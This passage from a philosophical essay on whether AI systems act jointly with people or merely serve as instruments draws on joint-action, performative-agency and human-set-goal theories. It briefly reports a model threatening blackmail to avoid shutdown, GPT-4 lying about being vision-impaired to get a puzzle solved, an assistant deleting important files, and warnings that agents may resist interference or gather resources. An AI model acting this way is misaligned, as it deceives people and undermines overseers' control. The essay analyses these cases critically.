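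The system is best at fitting its plans to Dora's, as it did when it rewrote the costs section. It does most of the adjusting, with little of the bargaining that Ann and Ben would do over the colour of a house. On Shapiro's version, this can still be joint action, because a subordinate is supposed to give way.

Each partner should also keep the intention only as long as the other does. A chatbot stops when Dora stops typing, but that doesn't show that it meets this condition, since a piano also falls silent when the pianist leaves. An AI agent that she has left drafting overnight will carry on after she has privately given up on Sunday opening, but so would a human co-author who hadn't heard the news. It matters more what the system does once it learns that she has dropped out. Even if it then stops, it may be responding to her withdrawal or just obeying an instruction.

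Common knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, partly because of Dora's own uncertainty. The outline and the division of work are on the screen, available to both her and the system. But she cannot know that the system intends that they write the report if she is unsure whether it intends anything at all, and most philosophers are unsure too. On Bratman's account, then, even a machine with the right intention could not have a shared intention with a sceptical user.

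Gilbert's theory at first gives a different result. Dora types "Shall we write this together?" and the system replies that it would be glad to. A similar exchange was enough to commit Jack and Sue to a walk. Dora also behaves afterwards as if she has standing to complain. When the draft leaves out the cost of heating, she tells the system off, and it apologises and adds the figure.

Köhler would say that the system has not committed itself to anything, because only beings with the capacities of moral agents can have obligations. Gilbert's obligations are not moral ones, but Köhler thinks they resemble moral obligations closely enough for the same requirement to apply, since breaking one opens a person to criticism in much the same way. A simpler reason for doubt, which does not depend on the system's capacities, is that a joint commitment binds both sides, and hardly anyone thinks that Dora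 owes the system anything. She can abandon the report without anyone's permission, and the system has no standing to rebuke her for the section she never wrote.

Köhler counts small children among the minimal agents, so on his reading of Gilbert, a toddler and her father cannot build a tower together. Gilbert may have described something important about adults who walk, marry or go into business together, but her account, read this way, looks too demanding as a general test of acting together.

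### Joint action without mind-reading

Some philosophers have looked for a less demanding theory than Bratman's because of how toddlers act with others. Many developmental psychologists think that children come to understand other minds partly by doing things with people, from around their first birthday. For example, they tidy up toys with an adult or take turns pulling handles to make a toy dog sing. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, points out that if the psychologists are right, these activities cannot fit Bratman's conditions. Those conditions require intentions about another person's intentions, and a child who could form them would already have much of the understanding that the activities are supposed to produce.

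Butterfill proposes that some joint actions rest on what he calls a shared goal. In his example, Amin and Bertram are getting a large barrel into a boat. Both men's actions are directed to the same outcome. Each can pick out the other independently of the task, expects the other to act towards that outcome, and expects it to come about through what they both do. If these expectations guide their actions sensibly and so coordinate them, Butterfill counts the result as a joint action. Neither man needs any idea of the other's intentions. A goal here is an outcome, not a state of mind, and the expectations need not amount to beliefs.

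This directly challenges the claim that all joint action requires a shared intention. It still excludes the self-driving car, at least ordinarily, because nothing in the car expects the passenger to do anything to help reach the shop. Dora's system is a better candidate for a partner. When it drafts the costs section to lead into a staffing section that does not exist yet, it behaves like something that expects her to write one.

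Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, also builds an account of shared agency for creatures that do not make plans, such as small children and some animals. The Edinburgh thesis *Joint action without and beyond planning* replaces common knowledge with a kind of openness that requires an understanding of goals but not of beliefs. That would remove one of Dora's difficulties, because she can see that the system is working towards the report without having a view about its mind.

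Butterfill allows that some joint tasks may need more than shared goals. Two people can lift a basket by its two handles without planning anything, but he thinks that people who paint a house together probably need a shared intention, because they have to coordinate their plans. Writing a report is more like painting a house. Dora and the system might share the goal of fixing a clumsy paragraph as they pass it back and forth, and still not write the whole report together in the fuller sense that involves a shared intention.

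His account also excludes coercion. If Hendrik threatens Arch into tidying away the toys, they may have all the right expectations, but Hendrik's control produces the coordination. The conscript on the bridge would therefore not be acting jointly with the army. The case of a machine that nearly always does as it is told is less clear. When Dora orders a rewrite and gets one, her control explains the result, but not why the system noticed the caretaker without being asked to look.

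The main complaint about Butterfill's conditions is that they are too easy to meet. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, imagines two bitterly divorced parents who both go to their daughter's chess tournament to support her. Each knows that the other is coming and sits well out of the way to avoid a quarrel. Their expectations match and even help them to coordinate, yet they are hardly supporting her together. Blomberg (2015), in *Shared Goals and Development*, gives another counterexample, though he thinks that a modest amendment can save the account. If the divorced parents meet the conditions, the fact that an AI system also meets them is not strong evidence that it is a partner.

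Story's own proposal is about children, but it fits AI assistants surprisingly well. A father says to his two-year-old, "Come help me make cookies!" She takes up his intention and acts on it without deliberating for herself, so they now share an intention that he formed. She even cracks the egg for his reasons, some of which have never occurred to her. Dora's request could pass her intention to the system in the same way, provided the system can have intentions and could understand and endorse her reasons. But Story also says that someone who acts on another's directive in this way functions essentially as an extension of that person's agency, which makes the system sound much like Dora's instrument.

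Story describes an experiment by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello that suggests a better test. Children of 18 and 24 months worked with an adult on tasks that needed two people. In one task, one partner had to hold up a cylinder while the other took out the object inside. In two of the four trials, the adult stopped halfway and stared at the child for fifteen seconds. The children often tried to get the adult going again instead of giving up or trying to manage alone.

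Dora could try the same thing by going quiet halfway through the staffing section. A chatbot will typically wait, and an agent may write the section for her. A system that asked whether she was coming back would be acting more like the children, but the question would be stronger evidence of partnership if the system could easily finish without her.

### Partner or instrument

Köhler thinks Dora is using an agent as an instrument, as people do when they ride horses, send dogs to find drugs or keep cats to catch mice. In an example of Nyholm's, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child does most of the robbing. Köhler says the child is the adult's instrument. He also notes that Nyholm's questions for locating responsibility, such as who can stop the car and who understands how it works, are the ones we would ask about an instrument. So with the instrument view,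 we may be able to identify the responsible people without a theory of joint action.

Nyholm can reply that he meant "collaboration" only in the broad sense, which needs no shared intention and in which even the conscript collaborates with the army. But in the case of the car, "the passenger and the car collaborate" and "the passenger uses the car, which is an agent" seem to describe the same facts.

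Dora's case differs more because part of the plan comes from the system. She has to find out what it proposes, and her own plan changes in response. Someone who uses a hammer has nothing comparable to find out from it. Köhler could rightly answer that a police dog also changes its handler's plans when it stops at the wrong suitcase. This kind of two-way influence comes in degrees, and animals show some of it.

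But people can use others and still act jointly with them. Dora might use a junior colleague's gift for statistics to impress the council, and still write the report with him. A shepherd uses a dog and also works with it. So the fact that people use AI systems as instruments does not show that they never act jointly with them. Köhler needs his claim about shared intentions to show that, and the minimal theories put that claim in doubt.

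In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) suggest that some exchanges with AI may be neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction, and they consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. That description fits Dora's system reasonably well, but it fits a thermostat poorly and a car not much better. The looser sense of collaboration seems to differ from tool use only where the person and the machine each have to respond to the other's plans.

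### Whether people feel that they act with a machine

Psychologists have studied what people experience when they share a task with a machine. Much of this work relies on intentional binding: when people do something on purpose, they tend to judge the time between their action and its result to be shorter than it was. Many researchers treat this shortening as an unconscious sign of feeling in control. When it also appears for a partner's actions, they take it as a sign of a feeling of joint agency.

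In a study by Obhi and Hall, participants tapped a touchpad to produce a tone, alongside a hidden partner who they thought might also be producing it. In fact, the participant always caused the tone (*Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*). According to *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, binding appeared with a human partner whether or not participants thought they had caused the tone. With a computer partner, it did not appear even when participants knew they had caused the tone. *Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across several studies, replacing the human partner with a computer or robot removed binding for both the partner's contribution and the participant's own.

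A newer experiment complicates that account. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student used a motorised arm to move a cursor on a screen and press one of two virtual buttons, then estimated the delay before a tone sounded (300, 500 or 700 milliseconds). They did 60 trials alone, 60 with a computer and 60 with each other. When two students worked together, the cursor sat midway between their hand positions, and each could feel a pull towards the other's. In the computer trials, the computer picked a button at random and dragged the student's hand towards it.

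The students then rated how intentional their button presses had felt, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average ratings were 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a human and −2.24 with the computer. But their average time estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so binding gave no sign of a special feeling of "we" between humans. Within the human pairs, the students who felt that they had acted intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not. They also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mostly reflects how well people can predict the effects of their movements.

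The computer in this experiment was a poor partner by design, because it never adjusted to the participants. In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) used iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. They found that participants had a sense of joint agency with iCub when the experimenters presented it as an intentional agent, but not when they presented it as a mechanical artefact.

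In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, a later study by Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026), a person controlled the robot, so it moved just as a human does. The researchers told participants this in one session and said in another that the robot was pre-programmed. In both sessions, participants' time estimates and brain responses were similar for their own actions and the robot's. The researchers take this as a sign of joint agency, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

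If they are right, the feeling can come from how a partner moves as well as from what people believe about it. It can also result from the interaction. Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues found that people were more likely to see iCub as an intentional agent after sharing a task with it than before.

None of this shows whether anyone acted jointly with a machine. Changing the description of iCub changed what participants felt, but it did not give the robot an intention or take one away. In the session with the supposedly pre-programmed robot, participants were dealing with a human being without realizing it. The feeling can also be missing when the partner is certainly human. Nearly half of the students whose estimates Woolford and Suzuki analysed (19 out of 41) did not feel that they were intentionally pressing the button in the human pairs, although both partners had to move in the same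 direction to press it. Bratman's and Gilbert's theories are about what people intend and what they owe each other, and the timing of a tone is at best indirect evidence of either.

A tone that follows within a second is also very different from a report that takes a week. Le Besnerais and colleagues suggest studying people as they edit text together online. Such studies would be a much better guide to Dora's situation.

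### What AI systems of 2026 can and cannot do

Köhler was writing about cars, weapons and game-playing programs. AI agents now make multi-step plans, ask about unclear instructions, and revise their work when the user's aims change. On the functionalist account, this behavior is good evidence of the abilities that the hierarchical version of Bratman's theory requires of a subordinate. It is weaker evidence on richer views of intention.

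The mathematician David Mumford (2026) argues in *AIs and Humans with Agency* that working with people requires a grasp of their thoughts, plans and emotions, which children begin to acquire at about four or five and which AI systems lack. Some of his evidence counts against this claim. In one of his examples, Anthropic gave a model the role of an office assistant and planted emails showing that the chief executive was having an affair. When the chief executive wrote that he was going to turn the model off, it threatened to expose him.

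Mumford presents this as a failure of social understanding. The threat was certainly bad conduct, but making it required working out what the man wanted to hide and what he would do to keep it hidden, which in behaviour is mind-reading. The model lacked what Bratman's interlocking condition adds, a concern to get its way through the man's own free intentions. It used coercion instead, as in the example of the car trunk.

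Mumford's other examples concern common ground, the background that partners can take for granted. An AI system running an office vending machine received a joke request for a tungsten cube, took it as a sign of demand, and ordered a stock of cubes that nobody bought. That trial was in 2025, and current models are much more capable, but Mumford reports similar trouble with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can answer emails and arrange meetings with little oversight. It was usually helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or replied to people in the wrong tone. A colleague who had shared an office with the user for a month would probably have known not to do either.

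Machines now show in their behaviour an ability to track what people want and believe, which they once seemed obviously to lack. They are less reliable at judging what a particular person takes for granted, though they may well improve. But better performance would not be enough to create the mutual obligation that Gilbert describes. Even if Dora's system became an excellent judge of library budgets and of Dora herself, she could still drop the report on Friday afternoon without owing it an explanation.

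## Performative agency: agency as something enacted in practice

Dora treats the AI system as a colleague when she tells it off for leaving out the heating costs, and as a piece of software when she drops the report on Friday and closes the window. Some writers think that a machine's agency lies in dealings like these, not in anything the machine has beforehand. "Performative agency" is a natural name for that idea, but the philosopher Mark Thomas Young uses the phrase to mean the ability to perform tasks, which he doubts machines have.

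### Young on machines and hidden people

In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) asks what we might mean by calling AI systems in science "agents". A footnote cites Nyholm's work as an example of theories of collaborative agency and Young's as an example of theories of performative agency. In all these cases, van Lier writes, "it is still the human that is the agent able to act". That is a fair description of Young's view, but it is wrong about Nyholm, who thinks that the car acts too.

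Van Lier's citation "Young (2021)" refers to a conference talk, *How Artifacts Acquire Agency*, which Young summarizes in SPT (2022), the abstracts of the Society for Philosophy and Technology's 2021 conference. Young thinks people are mistaken to sort technologies into tools, which operate by human agency, and agents, which operate by a technological agency of their own. A hammer does nothing until somebody swings it, while a welding robot seems to work by itself, but Young thinks the robot depends on human agency as much as the hammer does. In his view, so-called agents differ from tools in how that human agency is concealed, and he considers the concealment social rather than technological.

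In his 2023 *Techné* article, which grew out of the talk, Young writes of "machines" instead of "agents" and calls the disputed ability "performative agency". He argues that the common arguments for it do not show that anything other than a human can perform a task. This conclusion is more cautious than the talk's, since a claim can be true even if the usual arguments for it are bad. It also applies to more than machines, since if only humans could perform tasks, a sheepdog could not perform the task of penning sheep.

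A dishwasher illustrates Young's point. Somebody scrapes the plates, stacks them so water can reach them, puts in a tablet, and afterwards scrubs the roasting tin by hand. If "doing the dishes" means all of this, no dishwasher has ever done the dishes. It seems to do them only because people, without noticing, narrow the task to the part the machine does.

According to CORDIS's *How Artifacts Acquire Agency*, a European Commission report on his research project, Young also used historical work on early vacuum cleaners to show how we come to overlook human agency in what a technology does. The project drew on feminist studies of technology, where this is a familiar theme. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that household appliances had not freed American housewives from work, partly because chores that husbands, children and servants used to share now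 fell to one person. With a vacuum cleaner, for example, nobody else had to carry the rugs outside and beat them. Young later turned to maintenance, another kind of work that is easy to leave out when describing what a machine does "by itself".

His point about concealment applies well to self-driving cars. In another SPT abstract, Suzana Alpsancar describes how the company Waymo presents its product. Established carmakers such as Toyota and Jaguar supply the vehicles, and Waymo says it is "building the most experienced driver". Calling the system a driver makes it easy to forget the engineers and the people who clean the sensors and charge the batteries, even though nothing in the machinery hides them.

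Still, Young's argument supports less than he concludes from it in the talk. People can act even when they depend on others. A diver who mends an undersea cable depends on the crew pumping air from the ship, but the diver still mends it. The machine's dependence on people shows that it performs nothing only if people's contributions add up to the whole performance. They don't seem to in the case of the car. Engineers wrote the software and the passenger chose the destination, but none of them detected the cyclist. Young concludes that artefacts never act (the exclusive claim), but his evidence mainly supports the claim that they act only under humans (the dependence claim). It supports even that claim only in part, because cleaning a car's sensors does not amount to supervising the car.

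### What "performative" means

Engineers speak of a car's performance when they measure how quickly it stops, and AI researchers speak of a model's performance on a test. Young's question of who or what does the work is close to this ordinary use. The idea that agency is enacted comes instead from the philosophy of language.

J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that we sometimes do something by saying it. Someone who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" while smashing a bottle against the hull is naming the ship, not describing the naming. Austin called such utterances performatives. They cannot be false, but they misfire unless the right person carries out an accepted procedure in the right circumstances. A passer-by who grabbed the bottle and said the same words would not name the ship. On Gilbert's theory, the exchange that commits Jack and Sue to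 a walk works in much the same way.

Judith Butler took the idea further in *Gender Trouble* (1990), arguing that people produce gender by repeating certain acts under social pressure, until it looks like an inner fact that was there all along. Butler says the same about the one who acts. The doer takes shape "in and through the deed" and need not exist before it, and agency lies in the possibility of repeating the acts differently. This differs from performance on stage, which requires a performer who already exists, because Butler is trying to explain how the doer comes to exist.

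The anthropologist Lucy Suchman brought this approach to machines. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she asks how people enact humans and machines as similar or different in practice, rather than debating the status of humanlike machines. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle apply a related idea to current AI. They treat agency as social and reject the assumption, which they trace through decades of AI research, that it is purely a property of an individual system.

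Suchman and Young agree that the way people talk about clever machines hides a lot of human work, but they disagree about the humans' agency. Young thinks that once we see the hidden people, we see who was really performing the task. Suchman holds that persons are performative too, so agency is not something that humans already have and machines only derive from them. The enacted view therefore gives little support to the claim that only humans act, because if practice determines who counts as an agent, a change in practice could make machines count as agents.

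### A puppet, a stage robot and a vacuum cleaner

We learn some facts about a thing by examining it, while others, such as a ship's name, are true because people made them so. When we call an object an agent, it helps to ask which kind of fact we are stating.

In the story of a Punch and Judy show, Punch hits the policeman with a stick, but in reality the puppeteer is performing. Examining the puppet would not settle whether Punch is an agent, because the audience and the puppeteer together give him that status, which lasts only until the show ends. The same happens even in Japanese bunraku theatre, where three puppeteers work each main figure in full view of the audience, who learn to watch the puppet and ignore the people. This supports Young's view that concealment can be a social matter.

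Suppose a theatre uses a robot to play a butler. If a technician steers it from the wings, it is a motorised puppet. But suppose it finds its own way across the stage, and one night it goes around a chair that an actor has knocked over. On the functionalist account, going around the chair is something the robot does, whether or not the audience is watching, and we could find that out by examining its sensors and software. Being the butler, however, is a role that other people give it, and they could give the same role to a broomstick.

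The robot may be an agent in the thin sense in which Pettit's tidying robot is one, but it isn't a performer in the way an actor is. An actor knows that she has an audience and is playing someone else. Austin noted that a performative spoken by an actor on stage is "hollow or void", so if her character promises to marry someone, the actor has promised nothing. She could say the same words offstage and mean them. The robot could also produce them offstage, but hardly anyone would hold it to them, and nobody has given it the standing to make a promise.

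A robot vacuum cleaner is harder to sort out because there is no curtain. It maps the flat and steers around the table legs, and we can check that it does both. Its owners attribute much more to it. *"My Roomba is Rambo"* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) describes owners who gave their vacuum cleaners names and personalities, and some who rearranged their homes to suit the machine. The owner picks up the socks before the robot collects the dust, and empties the bin afterwards. On Young's view, the owner performs the task, and "Rambo cleaned the floor" hides that. It seems more accurate to say that the robot and the owner each do part of the cleaning, and that the name makes the owner's share easier to forget.

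### An agent one moment and a thing the next

People can switch within moments between treating a robot as an agent and treating it as an object. In *When a Robot Comes to Life*, Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2022) studied video recordings of families with Cozmo, a small toy robot that moves, makes noises and shows a pair of animated eyes. They analysed one episode in detail, looking at people's movements as well as their speech, and found that the robot's status changed rapidly. A family treats Cozmo as an agent when they speak to it and wait for it to respond, and as an object when they pick it up and put it somewhere else. The paper describes agency as a "transient phenomenon" that the participants achieve together.

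*Social Robots: Things or Agents?* (Morana Alač, 2016) draws on observations of a robot among preschool children, their teachers and the roboticists who built it. Alač argues that treating the robot as a thing and treating it as an agent are not simply opposed, because its social character depends partly on its physical presence in a room, where people can gather around it, point at it and touch it.

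These studies make it hard to believe that people first decide whether a robot has a mind and then act accordingly. They also weaken quick inferences from how people talk about a robot to what they believe about it or what it is like. If a mother says "He's tired" and then turns the robot off and puts it in a drawer, her remark is poor evidence that she believes it gets tired, and no evidence that it does. A detailed study of one episode can show that people shift between treating a robot as alive and treating it as an object, and how they do so, but not how common these shifts are. People may also shift more often with a toy built to seem alive than with a delivery robot.

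In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer explain the shifts without making agency depend on them. They argue that people take a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as they do a puppet. Someone can attend to the character at one moment and the plastic at the next without changing their mind about anything, just as a bunraku audience can notice a puppeteer's hands and go back to the play. On this account, the mother in the example would be speaking about the character and putting away the toy. This seems the simpler reading, at least for adults, though a three-year-old may have no firm view about which parts are depiction.

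### AI artistry as pretence

A similar explanation is available for the way people talk about art made with AI. Laurynas Adomaitis, in another of the SPT abstracts, reports using GPT-3, a language model from 2020, while writing the play *Alice* for the Lithuanian National Drama Theatre. Adomaitis gave the model the premise, in which a young lawyer called Alice enters the strange realm of the legal system, guided it through the plot, and used some of its details and twists in the finished play. The model never picked up the allusion to *Alice in Wonderland*, which current models would be much less likely to miss. A reviewer of such a play might write that the AI "chose" a cruel ending, or credit it as an artist.

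On one view, this is useful pretence. The philosopher Kendall Walton explains fiction as a game of make-believe with props, as when children agree that tree stumps are bears. In such a game, the reviewer can discuss the AI's choices, compare its early and late style, and ask what it meant, which may help people look closely at the work. The reviewer doesn't have to believe that the AI had anything in mind. If someone asks in earnest whether it wanted a cruel ending, the reviewer can say no without retracting the review.

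The pretence view differs from the view that artistry is enacted. When children pretend a stump is a bear, it is still a stump, whatever they say in the game. On the enacted view, there may be no such separate fact about who is an artist, because being an artist just is having a certain role in what people do. The pretence view also requires people to know they are pretending, so it doesn't cover a collector who buys a picture in the mistaken belief that the program suffered for it.

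Fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes do nothing outside their stories, but the twist that came from GPT-3 really is in the play, which is a problem for the pretence view. Nick Wiggershaus, also in an SPT abstract, raises the same problem for the idea that computer programs are fictions and answers it with a comparison to music boxes. A piece of music moves nothing by itself, but people can set up a machine that plays it. Defenders of the pretence view can similarly say that the text is real, that people built and ran the machine that produced it, and that only the artist is make-believe. But this assumes that the machine isn't an artist. Someone who thinks it is one will not accept that the reviewer is pretending. The pretence view therefore explains how we can talk this way *if* machines are not artists, but gives no independent reason to think they aren't.

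### Treating something as an agent

The main objection to the enacted view is that treating something as an agent does not show whether it is one. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings that chased, fought and hid from each other, though the shapes did none of this. People also make the opposite error, with far worse results. Slaveholders treated human beings as property, even though the people they enslaved went on acting, planning and resisting. If agency depended only on how others treat someone, it would be hard to say what the slaveholders got wrong.

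Researchers who study interaction can reply that they are describing how people give a robot a status and take it away again, not what the robot really is. Their description can be correct whatever is going on inside the robot. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that we cannot use the research to decide whether a machine itself acted, for example whether it was the car that braked.

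A bolder reply is that some things are what they are because people treat them that way. A banknote is money for that reason, and being an agent might be partly like being money. In 2016, for example, the US road safety regulator told Google that it would regard the software in the company's self-driving car as the "driver" when applying certain federal rules. As in Austin's example of the ship, the right authority followed an accepted procedure, and the software became the driver for the purposes of those rules. An advertisement could not have done this. The regulator gave the software a standing, meaning a place in a set of rules and expectations, but left its capacities, such as its ability to detect cyclists, unchanged.

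Defenders of the enacted view can add that people don't grant this standing at random. For example, a family will stop talking to a Cozmo robot when its battery is flat. That is true, but it supports the opposing view at least as much, because it suggests that people are responding to something they have found in the robot.

The enacted view seems right about standing but wrong if it is also meant to cover acting. When the car brakes for the cyclist, the passenger is reading and isn't treating the car as anything. If the braking is an action, it is one even though nobody recognizes it as such.

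Standing matters more for partnership, at least if Gilbert is right about what partners owe each other. Practices could change so that people expected Dora to give her AI system an explanation before abandoning a report, and took its complaint seriously if she didn't. That would remove one reason for denying that they were writing the report together. It would not satisfy Köhler, who thinks that a machine without the capacities of a moral agent cannot take on an obligation, however people treat it.

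## Whether machines lack agency because people set their goals

Young doubts that machines perform tasks because people do so much of the work. A more common argument for the exclusive claim, that only humans act, is that people give machines their goals, so whatever a machine does is really the people's doing. This argument would apply even to a machine that did all the work itself. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, and that AI systems have no real agency because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically.

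The argument that machines lack agency because people set their goals conflates two objections, one about where a machine's goals come from and one about how rigidly it behaves. If having goals set by people rules out agency, it does so for more capable machines too. The objection about rigidity may be true of one year's systems and false of the next year's, so it has to be checked against the systems in question.

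Suppose Ines, who runs an amateur choir, sends the same message to Tom, her part-time assistant, and to an AI agent that can search the web, send emails and make payments: "Book a hall for the concert on 12 June, for no more than £400." Each writes to several halls, finds that the cheapest has no piano, haggles with a church and pays a deposit. If Tom booked a hall and the AI agent didn't, some difference between them must explain why, and anyone who defends the exclusive claim should be able to say what it is.

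### The argument from human-set goals

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) gives the most detailed version of the argument about goals. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the software may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to get help. Popa points out that the workings of the software alone cannot explain why this is a sensible way to err. It is sensible because the designers wanted people to seek help.

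1. An AI system is a candidate for agency only if it pursues goals in changing surroundings, and does not just run through fixed steps unattended.
2. The goals of such a system come from the people who research, design and approve it.
3. If the system sets any goals itself, they are sub-goals that help it to reach the ones people set.
4. So whatever agency the system has depends on human goals.
5. Responsibility requires a more advanced kind of agency, in which the agent pursues its own goals.
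6. So AI systems cannot be morally responsible, and responsibility lies with the people and institutions behind them.

Popa says that AI systems can perform actions, so she is not arguing for the exclusive claim. She grants these systems "minimal agency", as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde defined it in 2009. By their definition, a minimal agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something in them by itself, according to some goal or norm. Popa's conclusion supports the responsibility claim and a version of the dependence claim in which machines depend on people for their goals, but not necessarily for supervision.

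The exclusive claim also requires that nothing acts unless its goals are its own. Popa discusses philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein who would say that an AI system only appears to have purposes, much as a butterfly's colouring appears to be "for" avoiding predators. Popa replies that the idea of minimal agency helps distinguish AI systems from simple artefacts. We can see from a hammer's shape what it is for, whereas a learning system's behaviour has a long and partly unintelligible chain of causes. This reply is weak, because a thunderstorm also has a long chain of causes that is hard to follow. A better reply is that Ines's AI agent writes to another hall when the first one turns it down, whereas the butterfly's colouring stays the same whether or not it works.

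### Where Tom's goals come from

People also set goals for other people. Ines set Tom's goal of booking a hall, and the army set the conscript's goal of holding the bridge. Employees and soldiers spend much of their lives pursuing such goals, and nobody concludes that they don't act.

A defender of the added premise will say that Tom has made the goal his own. He wants his wages so that he can have things he wants for their own sake, such as a warm flat and evenings with his friends. But evolution gave him his liking for warmth and company, and other people shaped much of what else he wants. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in a working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI*, that people acquire most of their goals through social learning. If acting required goals with no outside source, nobody would ever have acted. List (2025) argues similarly in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if a free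 choice required control over everything that had shaped one's preferences, no human choice would be free.

Popa can accept all this, because she doesn't say that animals choose their goals. She says that an animal's goals are survival and reproduction, while an AI system's goals serve people. Even if synthetic organisms could reproduce, she argues, we would explain their offspring by the aims of the research project. But a sterile worker bee spends her life feeding the queen's young, and people bred sheepdogs to herd for reasons unrelated to the dogs' own good. Feeding and herding are still things the bee and the dog do, so serving someone else's interests, even by design, seems compatible with acting.

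A machine might still be an agent even if somebody intended it to have its goal. Suppose Tom books a hall for a choir, then learns that a scientist selected the embryo he grew from to produce a man who would enjoy booking halls for choirs. He might wonder how free he had ever been, or how much credit he deserved, but he would have no reason to doubt that he had booked the hall.

The second premise, that the system's goals come from people, is also ambiguous. If it means that people caused the system to have its goals, it is true, but parents and teachers also caused Tom to have many of his. It is sometimes false if it means that people intended the system to have exactly these goals. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes a video recommender trained to maximise viewing time, and notes that its mathematical objective may differ from the one its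 developers intended. Chai and Railton warn that AI agents may make plans to stop people from interfering with them, or quietly channel resources to themselves. Popa could class such plans as sub-goals, often correctly. But booking the hall is also a sub-goal for Tom if he is doing it for the money, and he still pursues it.

Popa also considers a learning robot that is meant to entertain a child but starts running around the flat and knocks the child over. She argues that we need human goals and norms to see what went wrong, because a toy should entertain without injuring anyone. This is a good reason to consider the robot's purpose when deciding who should answer for the injury, but we can't determine from it who or what ran into the child.

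### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) does defend the exclusive claim, at least for current AI systems. It begins with a 2023 test of the language model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The testers suggested that the model hire a human worker online to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason about this, the model decided to make up an excuse and told the worker that it was a person with impaired vision. The testers had steered the model but had not told it to lie, so anyone who defends the exclusive claim must explain what the lie was, if not the model's action.

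Calderonio answers with a thought experiment about a fully automated car factory. A person presses the start button, and robots build a car. One day a part is missing, and instead of halting, the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. In Calderonio's view, the robots executed a program that already allowed for adaptation and did not decide to adapt. He thinks the same would be true of a factory that could make any object on request, because someone would still have to press the button and name the object.

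People respond to outside triggers too, but Calderonio thinks a trigger differs from a start button. Someone woken by an alarm clock may choose to stay in bed, and a person will eventually do something even if no alarm goes off. The factory does nothing until someone starts it, and then it can only finish or fail. Calderonio therefore denies that people *delegate* tasks to AI systems, because delegation usually involves the other party accepting the task, and a program can't do that if it is unable to refuse. On this view, Ines delegated the booking to Tom, who could have said he was busy, but she merely activated the AI agent.

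Needing someone to start it is a poor reason to deny that a system does anything afterwards. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. Similarly, a person revived by a paramedic is still the one who acts afterwards, even though everything he does depends on the paramedic having revived him.

Calderonio would reply that someone has to press the machine's button every time. However, a single press can now lead to many bookings. If Ines tells the AI agent to find a hall for every concert from now on, a scheduled check of the choir's calendar can start it working next spring without further instruction from her. Tom could work under the same standing instruction. If the choir folded, Tom would find something else to do with his spring, and the AI agent would not. That is a large difference, but it is hard to see why it should make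 only Tom's booking an action.

The claim about refusal also needs checking against current systems, since developers now train them to turn down some dishonest or harmful requests. Suppose Ines adds, "Tell them it's for charity," which is untrue. Tom refuses, and an AI agent may well refuse too. Calderonio foresees this and imagines a programmer adding a clause that lets the program disregard instructions. He says that the program would still be executing code when it refused, and that the will opposing the user's would be the programmer's.

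This is convincing for a single line of code, but less so when the refusal comes from training and no programmer foresaw the request. Calderonio could say that training also expresses the developers' will. But then he would be arguing only that the machine's refusals come from other people, not that it cannot refuse. Tom's refusal to lie also comes from someone else, since his mother taught him not to.

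Acting does not require acceptance either. Calderonio himself mentions that when someone forces a delegate to perform a task, responsibility does not pass to the delegate in the usual way. But the delegate still performs the task, just as a clerk who signs false accounts at gunpoint still signs them. So acceptance seems to matter more for responsibility than for whether anyone acted.

The remaining objection is that machines are deterministic. *AI Narrative Breakdown* adds that a chatbot's answers vary only because its developers built in some randomness. List replies that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and have alternatives at another. Each state of the AI agent's circuits may determine the next, but we explain why it chose the church over the school by describing its goals and information, and at that level it could have chosen either. If the brain is deterministic,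 much the same is true of Tom.

List does not extend this to every device. We can explain a thermostat or a simple chess program without mentioning choice, so he thinks we shouldn't credit them with it. Some readers will find his notion of an alternative too thin for free will. But we can't use determinism to distinguish Tom from the AI agent, because we don't know whether Tom's brain is deterministic too.

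### What a bacterium has and a chatbot lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models have agency, for a reason that does not depend on who gave the instruction. They belong to a tradition that explains minds through living bodies and their interactions with their surroundings. Their example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which meets three conditions for agency.

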